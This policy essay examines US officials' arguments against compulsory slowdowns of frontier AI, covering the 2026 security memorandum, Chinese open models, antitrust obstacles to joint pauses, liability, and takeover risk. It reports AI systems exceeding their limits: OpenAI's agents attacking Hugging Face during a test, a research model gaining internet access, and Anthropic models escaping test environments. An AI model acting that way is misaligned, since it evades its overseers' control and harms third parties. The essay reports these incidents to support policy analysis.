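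The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies. The Pentagon had already announced agreements in May with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Officials also had 90 days to plan how the agencies would get enough computing power. The plan had to include high-security data centres and a site for testing AI in national-security work, if Congress provided the money.

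The memorandum also requires the AI that these agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A system is steerable if people can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllable if they can monitor what it does and correct it when necessary. These two requirements are close to what researchers call alignment and human oversight.

Taken literally, this standard is very demanding, because nobody has fully solved alignment. In practice, agencies will have to settle for good test results or limit what they let the systems do. The standard also covers only the systems that agencies adopt, not models that a company is still training or testing, as OpenAI was when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

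Readers of the memorandum disagree about how it ranks speed and safety. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written with Horowitz, that it requires both. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The deadlines favour the second reading. Standard methods for testing AI systems were due for internal review after 120 days, at the same time as the faster purchasing rules, so agencies did not have to wait for the tests before buying more models.

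Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits, but doubted that people would trust this administration to carry out the safeguards. The privacy group EPIC went further in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), calling the memorandum's references to civil liberties "lip service".

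Trump's memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. Nguyen links these requirements to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its model for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other companies.

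The rule protects troops from losing a system during an operation. But a company that found a dangerous fault in a model already in military use would apparently need permission to switch it off. Horowitz also asks how the United States gains from cutting itself off from one of the world's leading AI companies. Excluding a leading developer is hard to reconcile with an order to buy the best models from many suppliers.

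### American companies that chose Chinese models

While the administration promoted American AI abroad, American companies were adopting Chinese models. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation led by their Republican chairs. The committees found that companies were adopting Chinese models because of their cost, ease of customisation and near-frontier performance, and that the United States lacked an open-weight competitor "at the price and performance the market demands". The Action Plan had promised leading American open models 16 months earlier.

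The committees looked closely at three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash also uses Chinese models, as does Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. A summary on Slashdot reports that Cursor's Composer 2 model is built on Moonshot's Kimi. These three examples do not show how common the practice is, and the chairs say much of the use is hard to track.

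These cases also complicate White House adviser Sriram Krishnan's definition of winning as market share. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States and had not paid any Chinese developer. Counting tokens by model would add this use to China's market share, although American companies earn the money from it.

The chairs fear a repeat of Huawei. American carriers kept buying its network equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model can be harder to remove than equipment because developers can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The low prices of Chinese models may also not last. According to the chairs, Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support, some new licences make large commercial users negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly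 considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

Download figures suggest that the trend extends well beyond three companies. In March 2026, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* argued that China was using open models to spread its technology and gather industrial data. According to the paper's figures, as given in an article on longform.social, seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face in November and December 2025 came from Chinese laboratories, and developers had built over 100,000 models on Qwen.

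Download figures overstate China's share of the whole market because they leave out the leading closed American models, which customers use over the internet. The figures are also a year old. They are good evidence that China leads in open models but weak evidence of who earns the most. The United States leads in chips, where Nvidia far outproduces Huawei.

Republicans in Congress have begun to respond. A bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones was moving forward in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Two senior House Republicans have also asked Trump to back low-cost American models (The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*).

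On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model that it presented as an American alternative. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on Amazon's own coding test and passed 65% of the tasks, compared with 85% for Opus. If that cost is per attempt, Ergo costs about 13% as much as Opus per completed task. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests. Ergo therefore narrows but does not close the gap that the chairs described, and it is too early to tell whether companies will switch.

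### Whether a slower frontier would cost sales

Most of this evidence suggests that commercial leadership does not depend on developing new frontier models as fast as possible. The export packages consist of products that companies can already supply. The Action Plan says that the bottleneck to benefiting from AI is slow adoption, especially in large organisations, rather than a shortage of models. Airbnb answered its customers with a model that was good enough, cheap and easy to adapt, and did not need the most capable one. Faster frontier development in the US would not by itself give Airbnb an American model like that, but Ergo might provide one even though it is well behind the frontier.

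Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use rather than to reach AGI (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). If he is right, the United States could build the most capable model and still lose the competition for customers.

A slowdown could even help sales. Under the AI Futures Project's 70% minimum for serving outside customers, companies now below that level would have more capacity to sell, which could lower prices.

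The administration's best answer is that frontier capabilities reach cheap models about a year later. Developers often distil small, cheap models from large ones, so slowing frontier development would eventually slow progress in cheap models too. More capable models also create new markets. A company that would not pay for a better chatbot might pay a great deal for an agent that can finish a week's work unsupervised.

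The lead also has commercial value. American companies can charge a premium for a closed model until someone offers a similar one for free. If six months at half speed cut the lead from 7.5 months to 4.5, they would have 40% less time to charge that premium. Part of the income from it pays for research and data centres. Foreign governments choosing a supplier for the next decade may care more about who will be ahead in five years than about who is ahead now.

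This is a serious argument against a long slowdown by the United States alone, but it is weaker against a short one. Companies that release new models less often spend less on training and can sell each model for longer. A customer with years of data and software on an American system is unlikely to leave because of a few months' delay. Customers who have already switched to Chinese models did so while the United States was ahead and developing at full speed.

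A lead in AI models matters most where the second-best model is not good enough, above all in cybersecurity. The House chairs report that the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) has released an open-weight model that can build complete cyberattack tools on its own. An American developer judged it comparable to Mythos Preview, a model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairs take this as proof that China is no longer safely six months behind. Five months is close to the usual estimate of the gap, but anyone can download Zhipu's model, and removing its safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars. Defenders with early access to a stronger American model can use the lead to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have something similar, and they lose a month of that time for every month the lead shrinks.

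## The case against compulsory slowdowns, argument by argument

Several of the US government's objections to a mandatory slowdown don't depend on competition with China. They concern whether companies need to be forced to slow down, who would benefit from a law, and whether legislators could write one that works.

### Companies can stop by themselves

On 13 September, David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they are the frontier, so the frontier slows down when they do. He wrote that if they did not want superintelligence, the simplest course was to agree that neither would build it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). A week later, Michael Kratsios told Fox News that a company that believed its technology was unsafe could simply stop, without anyone forcing it to. The Chinese news site ifeng, citing Business Insider, reports that he also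 thought the government already had enough tools to handle such problems.

This argument has considerable merit. No law requires a company to train a model, and its managers know more about the model than any regulator does. They can also act the same day, as OpenAI did twice in 2026.

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately stopped running frontier models on research tasks that could execute code or reach the internet, and let each kind of work resume only under stricter security. On 7 August, it also concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on the latest models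 it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. The policy had committed OpenAI to pausing at the Critical level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Anthropic did not join in, saying its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company withdrew this promise in February 2026, reasoning that rivals might not pause too.

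By 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the model strained OpenAI's computing capacity so much that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. By then, Altman was discussing a joint voluntary pause with rival laboratories.

The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes it as a halt to training and evaluation of the company's most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 28 September OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. The new version was more persistent at completing tasks, but the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). After its own models escaped from test environments,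 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

Sacks and Kratsios are therefore right that a company can stop to repair a known fault. Such a stop also looks bearable, since OpenAI launched a popular model within weeks of its first pause. But the two-week halt in August and the September pause total only about 25 days, far less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain, and the August halt covered only part of OpenAI's training.

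A company that paused alone would face the collective-action problem that AI companies often describe. Each company may believe it is more careful than its rivals and conclude that staying ahead of them is the safest course. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. He notes that no AI lab paused after the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, despite its tens of thousands of signatures. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

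OpenAI has since said that its pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but it has not said by how much. Sacks's answer to this problem was for the companies to agree among themselves, which raises antitrust questions.

### Competitors should get no antitrust waiver

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements among rivals to limit output, as illegal "per se", meaning that they will not consider any justification. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

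The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal contract to pause is much riskier. Companies would have a better defence if each separately hired the same auditor to run the tests and trigger the pauses, although one company's failed test would still hold up another's product. The features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

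The companies also cannot count on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which rests on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause in AI, because most of the people at risk are not parties to any transaction. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years litigating the question. Successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

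On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say this sequence proves that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The complaint contains no internal documents, and public support for the same idea is weaker evidence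 than a contract. Even so, the companies now have to defend themselves in court over a slowdown that has hardly begun.

Opponents of an antitrust waiver fear that rival companies allowed to discuss the pace of development would also use those discussions to protect their profits. Sacks accused the companies of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep rivals out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Another senior US official was more open and said that enforcers needed to hear more about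 safety collaborations before judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

Companies can already develop testing standards together, exchange some information about risks and evaluate each other's public models without an antitrust waiver, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their models in 2025. The lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law allows more cooperation than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, wants the rule of reason to cover safety testing, with "safe harbours" in which companies would know they were acting legally.

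Antitrust law leaves AI companies less room to cooperate as their joint work becomes more useful for preventing accidents. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument that fear of antitrust law may be keeping unreleased models out of joint evaluations. Dangerous abilities usually appear in those models first. Just Security adds that legal reviews take so long that busy researchers may not ask for permission to work with another company, and that start-ups have the most trouble paying for the reviews.

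A bill from Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, shows what a narrow waiver might look like. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies agree to delay or limit training or release to reduce specified dangers, including loss of human control and autonomous self-improvement. They would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing and, if sued, prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. That could be difficult, since a slower pace also saves money on training. The attorney general could ask a court to block a pact that was likely to increase the overall danger. The bill's list of dangers includes threatening uses of AI by countries such as China, so an administration could use this power against a slowdown that helped Chinese companies catch up. The bill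 has been with the Senate Judiciary Committee since July, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026).

As Felstead points out, a company that stops because a statute requires it to is not conspiring with anyone, so a mandatory slowdown largely avoids the antitrust objection to a waiver. An official whose main fear is a cartel should prefer a pace set by Congress to one that the companies negotiate. The administration refuses both, so a company can either slow down alone or coordinate with others and risk a lawsuit.

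### Leading companies want to shut out smaller rivals

Ferguson also said that, in seeking regulation, the companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to protect themselves from rivals. It is plausible because compliance often costs large and small companies similar amounts. A hypothetical cost of $50 million a year would be 5% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in sales, but 0.1% for one with $50 billion.

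Some people who favour regulation share the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. But unlike Ferguson, Karpf concludes that an unregulated race among a handful of companies is the worst option, and he objects to letting the industry police itself.

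The proposals would affect companies differently. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory outside testing for models above a compute threshold, with the government able to block unsafe releases. A start-up that trained small models, or built products on someone else's, would not be subject to this testing. The AI Futures Project would set percentage limits on how companies use their chips, so the largest developers would lose the most compute. The cost of embedded evaluators is closer to fixed, so it would be a heavier burden for the smaller frontier companies.

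The companies with the most reason to worry are well-funded challengers about to reach the frontier. If models needed certified alignment properties before release, the leader might already be selling a certified model while a challenger waited for approval. A speed limit that applied only to the most capable models would instead hold back the leader while others caught up. Lawmakers can therefore design the rules to reduce the risk of capture, for example by exempting models well behind the frontier and funding the tests with a charge that rises with revenue.

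Trump attacked the companies' motives with a different argument. "When, in the history of business," he asked, had industry leaders called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy"? Garekar reports that he then insisted the whole thing was a hoax. His argument is hard to reconcile with Sacks and Ferguson's, because a rule that bankrupts the leading companies does not protect them from competition. The two views are compatible only if the companies expect rules strict enough to stop newcomers but too weak to hurt the companies themselves. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that critics would accuse Anthropic of using rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

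Trump's question also has an ordinary answer, which is that a company that believes the danger is real, and that it would lose customers by slowing down alone, has good reason to want a rule that binds everyone. Sacks pointed to a more selfish motive when he told the companies that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. A shared slowdown would lower that exposure without giving rivals an advantage. Companies could have either motive without the danger being a hoax. Amodei's proposal would also let the government block Anthropic's releases, which is an odd request if the company only wants to protect its sales.

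### Fixed rules go out of date

Scott Kupor, co-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force Trump announced on 4 October, argues that rigid legislation could become obsolete immediately (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran who also runs the federal personnel office, said the worst course would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory system on it that had unintended consequences.

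OpenAI's experience supports him. When it announced its August pause, it was rewriting its safety policy, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. It had also focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and had to monitor more widely after the Hugging Face attack. If a developer struggles to keep its own rules current, Congress will probably do worse.

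But a law can impose a duty on developers, or include a trigger that brings restrictions into force, instead of setting a technical limit like the 10<sup>26</sup> operations in Biden's order.

| Kind of rule | Example | What may go out of date | What officials must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical limit | No training run above a set amount of compute | The number, as training methods improve | Very little |
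| Duty | No further training until the developer has shown that its safeguards are adequate | The kind of evidence that counts | Whether the evidence is convincing |
| Trigger | Restrictions begin when a model passes a test for a dangerous ability | The test, as models change | Whether the result is reliable |

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. A law that demanded them now would either stop training or force officials to accept weak ones. The proposed requirement would stay relevant for years,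 but how much it slowed development would depend on how strict officials were.

Under OpenAI's later proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each of a series of capability thresholds, and the limits would change as confidence in safety grew. One possible measure of capability is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has not yet said where the first threshold would be or how a company would pass it.

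Amodei's November principles mix both approaches. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit includes a fixed wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Kupor's objection applies to this wait, but it should go out of date more slowly than a compute limit. A 60-day wait allows about six rounds of self-improvement a year, and a 90-day wait about four, however efficient training becomes. Each round could still bring a bigger improvement than the last.

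Kupor's argument is therefore strong against writing technical numbers into a statute but much weaker against imposing duties. Duties are more flexible, but they give officials more discretion, and officials could use it against a company they disliked.

### A drug-style approval system would cause delay

Before Trump's June order, his economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the White House was studying a process for future AI systems "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine can be sold in the United States. Other officials quickly played down the idea, and Hassett later said nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*.

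Sacks warned that an "FDA for AI" could make the country lose its lead. He did not estimate how long approval would take, but drug reviews give some idea. The FDA aims to review a standard drug application in ten months and a priority one in six, and the trials before that take years. AI companies release models much faster. GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September, and OpenAI had already planned to release its successor when it announced the delay on 28 September. A ten-month review would leave customers several versions behind. It would also last longer than the American lead, if that lead is six to nine months.

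This is a good argument against copying the FDA's timetable, but Amodei did not propose that. He modelled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration and suggested tests for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A small set of tests can take far less time than a clinical trial. The Commerce Department has already reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google under a voluntary scheme, according to Curi. However, companies might be less cooperative with reviewers who could block a release.

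The only figure on the burden of safeguards, for or against these proposals, comes from OpenAI. The company estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. That overhead is substantial but does not amount to a delay of many months.

Requiring approval before release would also slow frontier development less than its opponents suggest. A company could keep training new models while officials examined the last one, so customers would bear most of the delay. Because approval applies only to release, it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came from agents in a test. A rule meant to slow development has to apply during training, where the delay is deliberate and its value depends on whether researchers use the extra time to make the models safer.

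### Existing law is enough

Sacks wants the threat of lawsuits to discipline AI companies. In an interview with Bloomberg, he agreed with former FTC chair Lina Khan that developers of unsafe AI could face civil and even criminal cases, ifeng reports. He told the companies to stop offering product safety in exchange for an exemption from antitrust law or liability.

Product liability lets people harmed by a defective product claim compensation from its maker. Under strict liability, they need to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm, not that the maker was careless. American courts have not settled how far these rules apply to software. The European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026, according to Constantin.

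The main advantage of liability is that officials do not have to predict which safeguards will work. The company decides, and pays if it is wrong. The prospect of paying also influences companies before anything goes wrong. But product liability normally covers products already on the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so victims of a similar accident might have to rely on other claims, such as negligence.

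Criminal law is harder to use because prosecutors usually have to prove intent, knowledge or recklessness. A company that ignored its own engineers' warnings might be guilty, but one that honestly misjudged a new kind of system probably would not be.

Securities law, which protects investors, works less directly. Kupor and other officials think outside audits and reports to company boards have legal consequences serious enough to rival government oversight. If an auditor warns a board that a model is dangerous and the company then tells investors it is safe, the investors can sue for fraud. The risk of a lawsuit gives directors a strong reason to read the report, but it does not oblige them to slow down, because a company can disclose a danger accurately and continue development.

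Litigation is also slow compared with AI development, because a court case can take years. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and by 11 September OpenAI had already paused some of its training and launched GPT-6 Astra.

A bigger problem arises when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion because it can't lose more than its assets. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $2 billion on a precaution that would remove the risk, although society would gain $8 billion. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". The gap between the expected damage and the company's expected loss widens as the possible damage grows, and no one could sue after human extinction.

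Sacks's example of a damaging cyberattack therefore supports his case, as long as the company responsible can pay for the damage. Amodei's botnet, which might cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, could exceed what a company can pay. Compulsory insurance would make more money available to victims, but insurers can run out of money too. Courts could also impose large penalties for near misses, so that companies paid for the risks they took even when no disaster followed.

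Sacks objects to an approval process that would override product liability, but Congress could require tests and preserve victims' right to sue. Drug companies, for example, still face lawsuits over medicines that the FDA has approved. Sacks has already accepted that existing law needs some additions. He told Bloomberg that the country should have transparency and auditing standards, provided that the auditors are truly independent of the AI companies.

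## What officials say about the risk of AI takeover

The objections to compulsory rules are stronger if AI is an ordinary dangerous product than if it could permanently escape human control. Trump has said that AI will not take over. Other officials have mostly talked about other subjects, such as the motives of people who warn of a takeover, the harm done by fear, the threat of cyberattacks or the need to beat China.

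### Trump's denials

On 10 September 2026, reporters asked Trump as he was leaving Dallas whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026). He worried that the United States would be "put in a very bad position" if it did not win. He put the American lead at about a year, which is longer than most independent estimates. Three days later, he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" but did not explain who they were, according to NPR.

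Trump went further on 14 September, writing on his social network, Truth Social, that the idea of "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was "a HOAX". Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) reports that he grouped it with the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports that he also compared it to climate change. The same day he telephoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and put him on speaker. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told the audience, as quoted in Scribner's *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (2026).

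Trump offered no evidence for any of this. Calling the danger a hoax also means accusing people of lying about it, which is a stronger claim than saying they are wrong. More than a thousand employees of competing laboratories had signed the July letter, and Jacob Coxon had quit his job at Anthropic over his fears. They may be mistaken, but it is hard to believe that they are all lying.

His position on safeguards is also unclear. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", but also that the government already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). The two statements are consistent if he meant that a president should use existing powers case by case. That could work against a company that breaks the law, but it would be less useful against a fault that neither the company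 nor the president had noticed.

### Blaming the people who worry

Trump told Huang that resistance to AI helped people who did not want it to succeed, who could be "political people" or China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). Vice President JD Vance wondered aloud why AI companies suddenly wanted the government to rein them in. Sacks suspected the companies of seeking regulatory capture and limits on their liability. Even if these suspicions are correct, they don't make an AI takeover less likely.

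Other officials have treated worry itself as the danger. Vance told an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He added that not all safety concerns would be dropped, but he stressed the threat of excessive regulation, which he thought could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

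Sacks made a similar argument at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2026. He called pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury" and feared that it would lead to 1,200 different state laws (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). He cited a Stanford report in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, saw AI as more beneficial than harmful.

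On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, responded to Coxon by warning against a "doom loop" of predictions about mass unemployment and the end of humanity. He told a defence conference that people's fears about AI came down to "fear of data centers, fear of change", according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). He thought the free market, industry cooperation and work with the government could reduce the potential harms.

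Unfounded fear does harm. A town that turns down a data centre because its residents expect robots to kill them loses tax revenue for nothing. But worry is harmful only if the danger is small, so Vance and Sacks's argument depends on something close to Trump's denial of the danger. The Stanford figures don't support that denial, because they measure whether people expect more good than harm from AI, and someone can expect great benefits along with a small chance of catastrophe.

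### The risks that officials accept

Officials take cyberattacks much more seriously than AI takeover. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had become involved in AI partly because of threats to the systems banks use to send money. That month Michael called the weaponisation of AI models concerning and said companies were responsible for protecting the models from exploitation, according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026).

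Official documents also focus on risks other than takeover. The Action Plan warned that the most powerful models might soon create new national-security risks, and listed cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but not takeover. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 defined the models it covered by their ability to hack.

The documents concede some of the points made by people worried about takeover. The Action Plan admits that developers often cannot explain what their models do, and Trump's June memorandum requires the AI that military and intelligence agencies adopt to be "controllable". This requirement shows that the government doesn't take control of AI for granted. It is not an admission that AI could take over, because an agency would want controllable software even if it feared only ordinary malfunctions.

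Officials have a practical reason to accept the risk of cyberattacks but reject the risk of takeover. Governments have dealt with hackers for decades, and an attack usually has a human attacker whom police or soldiers can pursue. But no human ordered the cyberattack on Hugging Face, and Amodei's botnet forecast describes the same kind of event on a much larger scale. An official who accepts that AI makes hacking much more dangerous already accepts that AI has the ability a takeover would probably depend on, and disagrees only about whether AI systems would ever use it for their own purposes.

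### Winning as the protection

Bessent has made the strongest claims about losing to China. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). On 3 October he gave a more specific reason, saying that Chinese models can be "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones but come without guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

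This is a reasonable argument about misuse. A strong model that readily helps criminals is dangerous, and defenders are safer if they have a stronger one. But the guardrails that make a model refuse a criminal's request are different from the methods that keep an agent from pursuing its own aims. American developers have not solved the problem of keeping agents under control either, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's. An American lead protects against takeover only if American companies are better at controlling their systems or use the extra time to become better at it.

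In September the Pentagon's top AI officer called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong response to demands for a slowdown (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The comparison to disarmament works for models that stay under their owner's control, as missiles do, but the two sides disagree about whether future models will.

### Differences inside the administration

The cabinet was divided by mid-September, according to Raw Story's summary of a report in The Atlantic. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, seemed open to regulation, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the federal government not to intervene. Curi adds that Bessent and Wiles privately encouraged some oversight, including the voluntary review of new models, and that Sacks and Michael feared new rules would reduce competition.

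Bessent's own statements are mixed. On 16 September he said the United States was willing to discuss "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). Stan reports that he and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, then talked in New York about rogue AI agents, as well as terrorists and other groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks. In October the US government was preparing to propose an emergency system for the two governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). Bessent evidently does not consider rogue agents a hoax, since he raised them with the Chinese government.

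Bessent nevertheless opposed relieving companies of responsibility. Pringle describes a CNBC interview on 21 September in which he imagined an employee announcing a 10% chance of extinction while the laboratories asked the government to take the liability "off of our hands". He said the administration would not do that and that the laboratories "can slow down any time they want to". On 3 October he complained of "alarmism without solutions", although International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) notes that he also saw a need to "prepare for every occasion".

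Liability would do little about a 10% chance of extinction, but Bessent may have accepted that figure only for the sake of argument. Amodei had also offered solutions, including embedded evaluators and capability checkpoints, so the complaint about alarmism does not apply to him. Bessent could still object that these solutions would give the government a job that belongs to the companies.

Kratsios said that a worried company could stop, which leaves open whether a takeover could happen. Emil Michael trusted the free market in September but sounded less trusting after he joined the Super Intelligence Force. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that he was ready to use export controls and other executive powers to restrain uncooperative companies. He evidently wants the government to have power over the labs, even though he dismisses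 the fears that lead others to ask for it.

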